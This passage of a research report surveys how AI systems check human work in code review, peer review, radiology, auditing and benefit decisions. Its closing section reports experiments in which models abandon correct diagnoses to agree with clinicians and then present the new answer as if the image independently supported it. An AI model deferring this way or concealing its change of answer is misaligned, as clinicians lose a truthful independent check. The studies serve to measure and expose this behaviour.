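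Follow-up doesn't fully remove verification bias, because a bug gets onto the list only if someone notices, reports and fixes it. Models may also have seen public code, and later discussion of its bugs, during training. When the researchers repeated the test on private code from a large company, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Memorisation may be part of the reason, but the private bugs were also less visible. Only 23% could be seen in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% of the public ones, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop.

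### Expert panels

Some work, such as peer review of scientific papers, has no test that settles whether a criticism is right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists spent 469 hours deciding whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

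| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones tended to be more important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of the best human. Each AI review was limited to five criticisms, while the human reviews had no limit and averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the AI reviewers, but it could also have helped them by giving them a reason to leave out trivial points.

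The experts did not always agree with one another. Two scientists judged 908 of the criticisms separately, and they agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the criticisms were correct, so two people ticking "correct" at random, but equally often, would agree about 80.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the share of the remaining distance that the experts covered:

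(85.8 − 80.3) ÷ (100 − 80.3) = 0.28.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kim and colleagues prefer a different statistic, which is less affected by lopsided categories and gives 0.82. When rating importance, the scientists chose the same one of three options only 59.9% of the time. One expert's verdict on one criticism is therefore a weak reference standard, though averages over hundreds of criticisms are steadier.

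The panel also had no complete list of what was wrong with each paper, so the study can't give a miss rate. Its closest substitute is the overlap between reviewers. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points a given human reviewer raised, while a second human raised 25.8%. All three AI reviewers together covered 46.3%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, though a tester using the human reviews as the answer key would have counted them all as false alarms.

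### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating how many errors are in a document, by comparing the errors two readers find.

Suppose a human finds 40 errors in a set of documents, an AI finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The AI has found 20 of the human's 40, or half. If it finds half of all errors, then its 30 must be half of the total:

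estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

The two readers have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so an estimated 10 remain unseen. With counts this small, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 50 to 70, even if every assumption holds.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the AI finds errors the human missed at the same rate as errors the human found. Suppose there are really 80 errors, 40 easy and 40 hard. The human finds 75% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, for a total of 40. The AI finds 62.5% and 12.5%, for a total of 30. If they work independently within each group, the errors found by both will average 18.75 easy and 1.25 hard, or 20 in total. The three counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 60, but 30 errors remain unseen instead of 10.

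If the readers have opposite weaknesses, they find fewer of the same errors, and the estimate comes out too high. Unchecked false alarms also inflate it. If 10 of the AI's 30 reports are wrong, it has found only 20 real errors, all of which the human found too. The estimated total then falls to 40, and the estimated number of unseen errors falls from 10 to zero.

The peer-review study gives some idea of how large the bias from overlap can be. Kim and colleagues paired up criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. About 3% of pairs from two humans made the same point, compared with 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers. The capture-recapture estimate is one divided by this share. (In the example above, 20 of the 40 × 30 = 1,200 possible pairs match, and 1,200 ÷ 20 is 60.) The estimated number of possible criticisms per paper would therefore be about 33 with two human reviewers and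 about five with two AI reviewers. Five is too low, because a single human review contains nearly nine. Kim and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it is crude because it uses averages across papers, but it is a good reason not to use two AI models as the two readers.

The match rates are themselves estimates. There were 65,704 pairs, far too many to compare by hand, so the researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge them. On a hand-labelled sample, it recognised 87.1% of true matches and 96.8% of non-matches. If 3% of pairs truly match, a judge with those error rates will report about 5.7%, and more than half of its matches will be wrong. The researchers corrected for this with

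true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The correction works well only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the full set as on the sample.

### Precision and recall in code review

Code review is one of the few areas where researchers have tried to measure both precision and recall (sensitivity). *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 174 real code changes, each of which introduced one known bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, reading each change once, found 27.0% of the bugs, and only 3.6% of its comments pointed to one of them.

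The precision is low partly because the test lists only one bug per change, while the figures imply about 1,320 comments, or seven to eight per change. A reviewer that wrote the same number of comments and found every bug once would still score only 13%. A model acting as judge rated 83.6% of the comments useful, but that includes advice on style. The true precision for bugs must lie between 3.6% and 83.6%, which is too wide a range to help anyone choose a tool.

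When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to go back and look for bugs it had missed, it found 32.8%, but the share of useful comments fell to 66.1%. This apparent trade-off between misses and false alarms may have come from the scoring. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a second version of the test, used three models as judges instead of one, and a second look improved both detection and usefulness for every model tested. Human judges might not settle the matter, since agreement between pairs of expert developers on 60 comments ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is full agreement.

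In the second version, the judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that read its comments could reasonably be pleased with it and never learn that it had missed the other 92% of the bugs.

Farrag reports misses and false alarms separately, so we can calculate precision, the share of rejections that are right, for work with different error rates. When the six models had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they passed 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. At those rates, about 94% of rejections are right if half the programs are buggy, 65% if 10% are, and 15% if 1% are. Many tests use a much higher share of faulty items than real work contains, so their precision figures will be too high for daily use even if the checker's miss and false alarm rates stay the same.

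Asking only for a verdict reduced false alarms to 3.7% of correct programs. As Farrag notes, OpenAI's earlier work on model critics in 2024 similarly found that longer critiques can include more invented defects or focus on trivial ones.

*Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026), published by Greptile, reports that the company's own code reviewer had 76.2% precision and 50.6% recall on 30 July 2026. Martian, a separate company, runs the benchmark and bases these scores on how developers respond to automated comments in public projects. *AI code review benchmarks*, a page from the rival vendor Qodo, cautions that a comment someone acted on is only a proxy for a correct one. Developers sometimes make needless changes to satisfy a reviewer and sometimes ignore correct warnings.

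| Test | What counts as an error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pereira and colleagues, GPT-5.2, one reading | One known bug per change | 27.0% | 3.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, five comments | Bugs that escaped human review | 64.2% | Not measured |
| Butler, Greptile | Issues inferred from developers' responses | 50.6% | 76.2% |
| Farrag, average of six models | Bugs planted in short programs | 99.2% | 65% if 10% are buggy |

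The tools can't be ranked fairly from this table, because the tests differ as well as the models. A fair comparison would run the tools on the same changes, with the same limit on comments and the same judge.

### When the answer key is wrong

Every method so far relies on someone knowing the right answer. Farrag repeated an earlier study in which models seemed to reject a large share of correct programs. With the original labels and scoring, six models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct. But for one of the source collections, the test code defined its checks and never ran them. Farrag audited the labels, then found defects in another 79 programs that had passed the audit. With the labels corrected, the rejection rate was 5.9%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the audit also changed which programs were in the test, but many of the supposed false alarms were correct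 rejections.

Something similar happened in *TheoPhysEval*. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems besides the one it failed. When they looked more closely and consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case. Nobody had asked Astra to check the solutions, but its differing answers led the researchers to the errors, as a second reader's flag would have.

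This will happen more often as models improve. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 4% of problems and a model is wrong on a different 2%. The key will be wrong in two-thirds of their disagreements, and a tester who trusts it will report a 6% error rate for the model, three times the true rate.

Rechecking only the disagreements creates a smaller bias. If the answer key and the model's answer contain the same mistake, perhaps because both rely on a faulty formula in the literature, the answer is marked correct and nobody rechecks it. Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking only the answers they had marked wrong. The bias is probably small in their case, because most of the answers are numbers, and two solvers would rarely arrive at the same wrong number.

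*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. A physicist from the relevant subfield first checks whether the question makes sense and the reference solution is right, and only then judges the model's answer. Each case is classed as an error in the benchmark, in the model's answer or in the grading. For some of the tests, the physicists repaired faulty questions where they could, for example by adding a missing boundary condition.

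An AI can also check the answer key before the test begins. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the problems and official solutions from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, a contest for school students. It found a few errors, which the researchers confirmed, and they found no mention of these errors elsewhere. They don't report what share of the errors it missed, which would be hard to work out without a better key than the official one.

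## What AI finds when it re-reads cases people have already judged

Hospitals, auditors and benefit offices keep large archives of work that people have already judged. Running an AI checker over an archive is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk. It also tests the checker on real human errors, though someone still has to work out which of its flags are right.

### Chest X-rays after sign-off

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) re-read 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. Radiologists had already signed off every report.

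The software, made by Oxipit, has two parts that run separately. One checks the image for seven kinds of finding that could harm the patient if missed. These include nodules (small spots that may be cancer), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid, as in pneumonia) and pneumothorax (air that has leaked out around the lung). The other uses fixed rules to extract the findings from the radiologist's written report. The software then compares the two lists and flags the X-ray if the image seems to show something the report doesn't mention.

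A radiologist employed by Oxipit looked at every flagged case and sent the ones that seemed to matter back to the hospitals, where another radiologist made the final decision.

| Stage | X-rays |
|---|---:|
| Re-read by the software | 25,104 |
| Flagged | 5,289 |
| Judged a relevant miss by the outside radiologist | 47 |
| Confirmed by the hospital | 35 |

The 5,289 flags yielded 35 confirmed misses, or about 151 flags per miss, a precision of 0.7%. This was manageable only because the outside radiologist could dismiss most flags at a glance. The radiologist got through the whole list in less than five hours, or about three seconds per flag and roughly eight minutes per confirmed miss. At a minute per flag, it would have taken 88 hours, or two and a half hours per miss.

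Some of the false flags came from loose wording in the radiologists' reports. In a random sample of the flagged reports, 18% used phrases such as "known extensive disease", which don't name each finding, so the software had nothing to match against the image.

The 35 confirmed misses were 25 nodules, six small pneumothoraces and four consolidations. One nodule, in a 63-year-old patient with ovarian cancer whose X-ray had been reported as normal, turned out to be a metastasis. The hospitals rejected 12 of the 47 cases they received. In three of these, the finding was already known and hadn't changed since earlier images, which the outside radiologist could not see.

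Nobody re-examined the 19,815 X-rays that the software did not flag, so its miss rate is unknown (the verification bias described earlier). Nobody rechecked the 5,242 dismissed flags either, and a person working at three seconds a flag may well have dismissed some real misses. Topff and colleagues cite older studies in which radiologists disagreed on 1 to 3% of ordinary X-rays. If 1% of the X-rays in this study had contained a relevant miss, there would have been 251 misses, and the process would have caught only 14% of them. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since many disagreements don't matter to the patient, but the study can't rule it out.

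The design also can't catch cases where a radiologist reports a nodule but wrongly calls it harmless, because the two lists match and the software flags nothing.

### Fewer false flags

In other re-reading studies, the AI raised far fewer flags for each miss it found. The second and third rows below come from earlier studies by Hwang and colleagues and by Cavallo and colleagues, as Topff and colleagues report them. The last row comes from *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli*.

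| What the software looked for | Cases | Flags | Confirmed misses | Flags per miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven findings on chest X-rays | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |
| Abnormalities on chest X-rays reported as normal | 4,208 | 694 | 103 | 6.7 |
| Nodules over 6 mm on emergency CT scans | 19,246 | 50 | 34 | 1.5 |
| Lung clots on heart CT scans | 1,534 | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |

The rates of confirmed misses were similar, at 1.8 per thousand for the emergency CT scans and 1.4 for the Dutch X-rays. The main difference is that the software flagged 21% of the X-rays and only 0.3% of the scans. A CT scan is easier to read than an X-ray, which flattens the whole chest into one picture, and software that looks for only one kind of finding has fewer ways to be wrong. The CT software may also have a stricter threshold and leave more misses unflagged, but we can't tell from these counts.

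In the heart-scan study, the second look confirmed a clot in 12 of the 17 flagged cases. The reports for two of those 12 cases had mentioned the clot, but the report-reading software overlooked it. The original readers had therefore missed ten of the 22 known clots, or 45%. The 22 don't include any clot that both the radiologist and the AI missed. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, which tested clot-finding software on 5,042 scans, did check cases that the AI had called negative, but only 2.2% of them.

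In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having two senior radiologists label all 95,582 reports in their main sample, flagged or not. The reports came from a Chinese hospital where a senior doctor reviews each junior doctor's draft, and 4.6% still contained an error. Alibaba's language model Qwen3 caught 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of the reports it flagged were faulty.

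Those are remarkable figures for a checker, but the task was much narrower than re-reading the scans, because neither the model nor the two radiologists saw the images. Every error was visible in the text alone, such as a clear fracture line in the findings followed by a conclusion of no fracture, or a right leg recorded as a left. If the original radiologist had overlooked a nodule and never mentioned it, the report counted as correct. The model also did worse where it had to judge meaning. When it reported a contradiction between the findings and the conclusion, it was right 75% of the time.

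Researchers can also start from errors that someone has already corrected. Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, ran a different program on 279 chest X-rays whose reports radiologists had later amended, and it detected 96% of the missed or mislabelled findings. But they had excluded another 302 amended reports because the program couldn't assess the relevant findings, such as tubes, hernias and broken collarbones. If those count as misses, the detection rate falls to about 46%. Errors that nobody noticed are in neither group and are probably harder to find.

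### Do people and AI miss the same cases?

The rescue rate depends on how far the two readers' errors overlap, and some re-reading studies have measured that overlap.

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 cancers from the Australian screening programme. Each woman had an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had independently read as normal. A panel reviewed those earlier images and judged that a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have led to action. The better of two AI models detected 83.0% of these missed cancers, compared with 89.5% of the others.

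Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding the model to two radiologists could find over 82% of the cancers they now overlook. That seems too strong. The model also detected nearly 90% of the cancers that the panel could not see on the earlier images even in hindsight, which suggests that it was reading the later images, on which the cancers had been diagnosed. If it read the later images of the overlooked cancers too, those cancers had had more time to grow, and the 82% figure doesn't show how many the model would have caught at the time the radiologists missed them. The comparison between the groups of cancers is still informative. Cancers that people find hard to locate also seem to be somewhat harder for the model. Two radiologists drew boxes around each cancer, and the model's sensitivity fell from 95.5% where the boxes matched almost perfectly to 90.8% where they matched poorly.

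The overlap is far from complete, though. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those people missed. A 21 mm tumour is not small, so at least some human misses are probably lapses of attention or judgement that software could catch. The sample is tiny, and because it contains only disagreements, it can't show how often both were wrong.

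Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, measured the overlap on a much larger scale. They used 2,133 written case descriptions, with 40,762 answers from physicians, and asked five language models for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

| First reader | Right diagnosis missing from the first reader's list | Models' lists then contained it |
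|---|---:|---:|
| One physician | 49% of cases | 31–51% |
| Five physicians together | 22% of cases | 17–32% |

Across all cases, the models listed the right diagnosis 46 to 66% of the time. Assuming the top figures belong to the same model, it missed 34% of all cases and 49% of those a physician had missed, a rate 1.4 times as high. The effect is stronger in the second row. Five physicians together miss far fewer cases than one physician does, but those cases are harder, and even the best model listed the right diagnosis in under a third of them.

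When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely than usual to put the same diagnosis first. That is useful in a second reader, because a different answer gives the physician a reason to reconsider even when it is also wrong. Pairs of models gave the same wrong answer more often than a physician and a model did.

These rates are a poor guide to current practice. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, and today's would presumably catch more. An expert panel chose the cases partly for their teaching value, which may be why physicians missed so many. A model also got credit if the right diagnosis was anywhere on its list, so the physician would still have had to pick it out.

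### Re-reading a whole ledger

In accounting, the archive is the general ledger, the company's full record of its transactions. An auditor who tests a sample of entries learns nothing directly about the rest. Audit analytics software tests every entry and gives the auditor a list of exceptions to examine. This removes the risk that a misstatement lies outside the sample, but the tests may still miss it, or the auditor may look at the exception and dismiss it.

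The simplest tests are fixed rules that flag, for example, entries posted at a weekend or amounts just below the level that needs a manager's approval. Another test compares the first digits of the amounts with Benford's law, a pattern in many natural sets of figures in which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and under 5% with 9. Invented figures often don't fit this pattern. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026) notes that such rules are limited to known patterns and can produce many false positives. *AuditCopilot* (2025), which tries language models on the task instead, describes the same problems.

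Newer software learns what is normal for a company and scores each entry by how unusual it is. The auditor starts at the top of the ranking and stops when time runs out. International guidance doesn't require auditors to follow up every item that automated tests flag, so the ranking largely determines which ones they check.

In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five types of anomaly in the ledgers of four real companies and compared nine detectors. On the largest ledger, which had about 280,000 entries, three of the detectors placed an average of 98 planted anomalies in their top 100. But at least 95.8 of the 100 were a single type, entries posted to an account the company had never used before. The detectors try to reconstruct each entry from patterns in the rest of the ledger, and each account has its own column in the data. A new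 account fits no learned pattern, so these entries ranked highest and left little room for anything else.

An auditor who found 98 real anomalies in 100 flags would learn very little about the other four types, but would naturally trust the list. Gronewald and colleagues therefore propose a score that allots each type an equal share of the list, here 20 places, and gives no credit for hits beyond that share. The 95.8 hits then earn full credit for only one of the five types, or 0.20, and the remaining two or so hits add about 0.02. A detector that found only a third as many anomalies, but of several types, scored at least 0.28.

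Feedback from the auditor may not solve this. On an artificial ledger with eight types of anomaly, the researchers gave another detector the correct answers for the reviewed entries. Its hits per 100 reviews rose from 40 to 68, but the number of anomaly types it found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0.

These results don't show how many exceptions in a real audit are misstatements. Real misstatements are rare and almost nobody labels them, so the researchers had to plant anomalies, despite the drawbacks of testing on planted errors. An unusual entry can also be correct, as when a company records the sale of its head office.

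### Simulated review of food-benefit decisions

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses real cases to study a hypothetical checker. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food, and state officials decide how much each household receives. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay for part of those benefits, so states have a strong reason to check decisions before paying.

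The simulation starts from errors that government reviewers found in a random sample of cases from 2024. No AI read any files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that an AI would flag 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file, and that 80% of its flags would point to real errors. The simulation also assumes that staff would spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors flagged. Under those assumptions, staff would fix 64% of the traceable errors. Income that a household never disclosed leaves no trace, so the simulated AI can't flag it.

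The main alternative was a statistical model that ranks cases by risk but doesn't identify what is wrong with them. Staff would then spend ten minutes searching each part of a case, with an assumed 50% chance of correcting the errors there. Of the 27 states (counting Washington, D.C.) that started at or above the 6% limit, the AI alone brought 19 below it, the risk model 25, and the two combined 26. In the median state, using the risk model alone took about seven times as much staff time as the combination.

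Chohlas-Wood varied most of these assumptions, and the combination stayed cheaper in most states. The number of states that the AI alone could bring below the limit ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which errors it could detect. But the simulation never separately varied the share of flags that are real, which differs more between the studies above than any other rate, from 0.7% for the chest X-rays to 90% for the report texts. If only 10% of flags were real, staff would check ten flags for each real error instead of 1.25, and the eightfold increase in time spent on flags could eliminate most of the saving.

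### Simulated double reading of mammograms

Breast screening archives record the separate decisions of two human readers and, after a few years, who developed cancer. Researchers can therefore replace the second reader's decision with an AI's and work out what would have changed.

*Can AI be a second reader in breast cancer screening?* (Ridley, 2020) reports an early simulation on 40,588 British mammograms. The first reader alone had found 89.4% of the cancers, and adding the AI raised this to 95%. But the AI and the first reader disagreed on 18% of the mammograms, compared with 3% for the two human readers, so six times as many cases would have needed another opinion. The data also left out interval cancers, so the simulation couldn't credit the AI with finding a cancer that both people had missed. A later simulation, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent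 reader for double reading*, covered 275,900 mammograms and found accuracy no worse than with two human readers, with 30 to 44.8% less work.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 39 months of follow-up on 115,973 women to count the cancers that both human readers had missed. With Google's AI as the second reader, cancer detection rose by 17.7% and total reading time fell by 32%, even though arbitration readings rose by 60%. The first reader and the AI caught 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two human readers had caught.

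When the AI flags a woman whom both human readers cleared, the archive has no arbitration decision to show whether she would have been recalled. For two of the five screening services, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, filled that gap by asking 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate 8,732 cases. The table gives the share of cancers that at least one reader flagged before arbitration, and the share still recalled after it.

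| When the cancer was diagnosed | Two people: before | Two people: after | Person and AI: before | Person and AI: after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At this screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Before arbitration, one human reader and the AI together flagged 17% more cancers than two human readers did, roughly what Kelly and colleagues' simulation would suggest. After arbitration, the advantage fell to 2.5%, which could easily be chance. The AI had flagged many cancers years early, but the arbitrators decided not to recall most of those women.

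The arbitrators had a hard job. They overruled 74% of the AI's false recalls, and without that the programme would have called back thousands of healthy women. Of the 93 cancers that the AI had flagged and they dismissed, 84 had a known location. In 36 of these the AI had not marked the right place, so its recall was right more or less by luck. It marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24. Many of the early cancers may also have shown few visible signs. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at 119 interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of 46 such cancers, an AI marked the right place in 16 and a wrong place in 11.

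Even this study only partly tests how people respond. The arbitrators knew that no woman's care depended on their answers, and they had little time to learn when to trust the AI. The first readers had made their decisions years earlier, without AI. If they had known that software would check their work, they might have read less carefully or left borderline cases for it to catch.

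## Experiments on whether the AI gives way to the human it checks

A checker that adopts the human's answer can't correct it, even if it reads the case well on its own. Evidence of this problem emerged almost by accident in a trial designed to test whether doctors should consult an AI before or after forming their own view.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients, along with a version of GPT-4 customised for diagnosis. They randomly assigned each small session of doctors to use the AI either first or second. The 27 doctors in the AI-first sessions could use it from the start. The other 43 first answered alone, using ordinary references, and then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The researchers had instructed the AI to list its own five diagnoses, compare them with the doctor's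 three and comment on both. The doctor could then revise. Graders marked each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Doctors alone | 75% |
| Doctors who consulted the AI second | 82% |
| Doctors who consulted the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both AI groups clearly beat the doctors working alone, and the three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance. The 75% comes from the second group's first answers, so some of that group's gain may have come from looking at the case again. On the final diagnosis and next steps, consulting the AI second raised the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

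The researcher who ran the sessions noticed in the transcripts that the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, often resembled what the doctor had just pasted in. Everett and colleagues therefore took 29 cases from each group and counted how often the AI's list contained all three diagnoses that a doctor had given before using it. This happened in 14 cases (48%) when the AI answered second and one case (3%) when it answered first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

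The AI had explicit instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. But those answers were already in its input, and a language model cannot reliably ignore part of its input. The overlap also left little room for new ideas, because if all three of the doctor's diagnoses were among the AI's five, it could add only two more.

The analysis was small and unplanned, but a later experiment had a similar result. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran GPT-4o on the same cases with and without the doctors' answers, using 67 of those answers and repeating each run 20 times. The share of AI lists that included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 8.3% without the doctor's answer to 79.4% with it.

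### When agreeing is reasonable

The overlap shows that the doctor's answer influenced the AI, but not that the AI made more mistakes. A doctor's opinion is evidence about the patient, and a good reasoner would use it.

Suppose the case notes favour diagnosis A over diagnosis B by 60% to 40%. A doctor who picks the right one of the two 75% of the time picks B. If the doctor's errors are independent of whatever makes the notes misleading, the odds on B are now

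(0.40 × 0.75) : (0.60 × 0.25) = 2 : 1.

B has a 67% chance of being right, so an AI that switches from A to B is giving the best available answer. But it is failing as a second reader, because the doctor never learns that the notes pointed to A. If the doctor treats the AI's answer as an independent opinion favouring B with 60% confidence, the doctor counts their own judgement twice and B seems 82% likely.

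Counting shared diagnoses doesn't distinguish sensible updating from deference, because the count doesn't show who was right. A better test is how often the AI abandons a right answer when the human is wrong. To interpret that rate, we also need to know how often the AI accepts a correction when the human is right.

Lopez and colleagues measured both, using 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Some configurations let the model reason at length before answering. After a model chose a diagnosis, the researchers presented it with a clinician's argument for a different one. The argument was for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had been right, and for the correct diagnosis if it had been wrong.

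| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 45.7% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 5.6–7.3% | 26.3–27.5% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 6.6% | 11.9% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time the clinician disagreed, so its agreement was no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning was roughly four times as likely to switch when the clinician was right than when the clinician was wrong, so its agreement was some evidence. But it rejected nearly three-quarters of the valid corrections. This is probably the better fault in a second reader, because the clinician can dismiss a false alarm, whereas a checker that gives way too easily withdraws correct warnings.

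A clinician can also mislead a model without arguing. In another part of the experiment, the researchers removed the right diagnosis from a clinician's list and showed the list to the models. On average, the models then included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often. This improvement is weak evidence of their value as checkers, because they could achieve it by copying the list, and a clinician who has already thought of the right diagnosis doesn't need a checker to repeat it.

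### A radiologist's word against a tool's

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, ran a pilot that gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model answered from the image alone and then received a claim that always contradicted the correct answer. In one version, the claim came from an image-analysis tool that the model could call. In the other, it was a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table covers only the questions that the model first answered correctly.

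| Model | Right at first | Dropped after the tool's claim | Dropped after the radiologist's claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

Opus 5, the strongest of the four by Anthropic's ranking, dropped a correct reading in 10 of 13 cases when the claim came from a radiologist and in only one when it came from the tool. The word "radiologist" may not be the reason, because the model automatically received the radiologist's claim as ordinary text, but received the tool's claim as structured data and only if it called the tool. Sonnet 5 never called the tool in seven of its 15 cases, and the researchers counted those as resisting the claim even though the model had not seen it. In the other eight cases, it gave way to the tool three times.

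Opus 5's resistance to the tool may not reflect good judgement either. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false, so it may have ignored the tool.

The sample is also tiny, as the researchers had planned to test 251 cases and stopped at 20. Opus 5's rate of giving way to the radiologist is based on 13 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 95%. When the researchers reworded the sentence that introduced the radiologist's claim, Opus 5 gave way in as few as seven of the 13.

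Giving way could have been reasonable, because Opus 5 answered only 72% of the questions correctly on its own. If a radiologist would answer 90% correctly, and the two made errors independently, the radiologist would be right in about 78% of their disagreements. The pilot had no version in which the radiologist was right, so it can't show whether the model distinguished good claims from bad ones.

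After changing their answers, the models almost never mentioned that the claim conflicted with their earlier answer, and they often cited the image as support for the new one. In one case, Opus 5 first described both halves of the diaphragm as having a normal dome shape. After the false claim, it reported that the dome had been lost, in agreement with the radiologist. A doctor who saw only the second answer would take it for independent confirmation.

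A larger experiment tests the effect of a claim's source separately from the effect of how the claim is presented. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 written cases, then presented a wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. Every model's accuracy fell after it was shown the opinion attributed to clinicians, with drops of 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points.

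For GPT-5-mini, the gap was about 14 points. When the researchers changed only the label describing the source and kept the rest of the conversation identical, the gap shrank to 6.9 points. The label therefore has an effect of its own, but other differences in wording seem to explain about half of the original gap. Such differences may also have inflated the pilot's much larger gap.

GPT-5-mini abandoned 159 correct answers after seeing the clinicians' opinion and 20 after seeing the neighbours'. It could have said it was undecided, but did so in only 43 of the 159 cases. In the other 116 it switched to a wrong diagnosis, which was the one the clinicians had suggested 88% of the time. The four models trained for medicine deferred more than the general ones on most of the cases. Perhaps their training material rewards agreement with doctors, though the models differ in too many ways to be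 sure.

### Rank, reasons and repetition

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, varied the clinician's role on 308 exam-style questions. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a medical student's answer in 3.5% of disagreements and to a specialist's in 14.4%. When the medical student was right, Sonnet 5 did 4.2 points worse than with no advice. If a hospital used such a checker on trainees' work, the AI could therefore dispute correct answers because a trainee gave them.

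The researchers also made up track records for the clinician and the AI. In the most extreme one, the clinician had got all nine previous cases right and the AI had got all nine wrong.

| Record given to Claude Sonnet 5 | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.6% | 32.2% |
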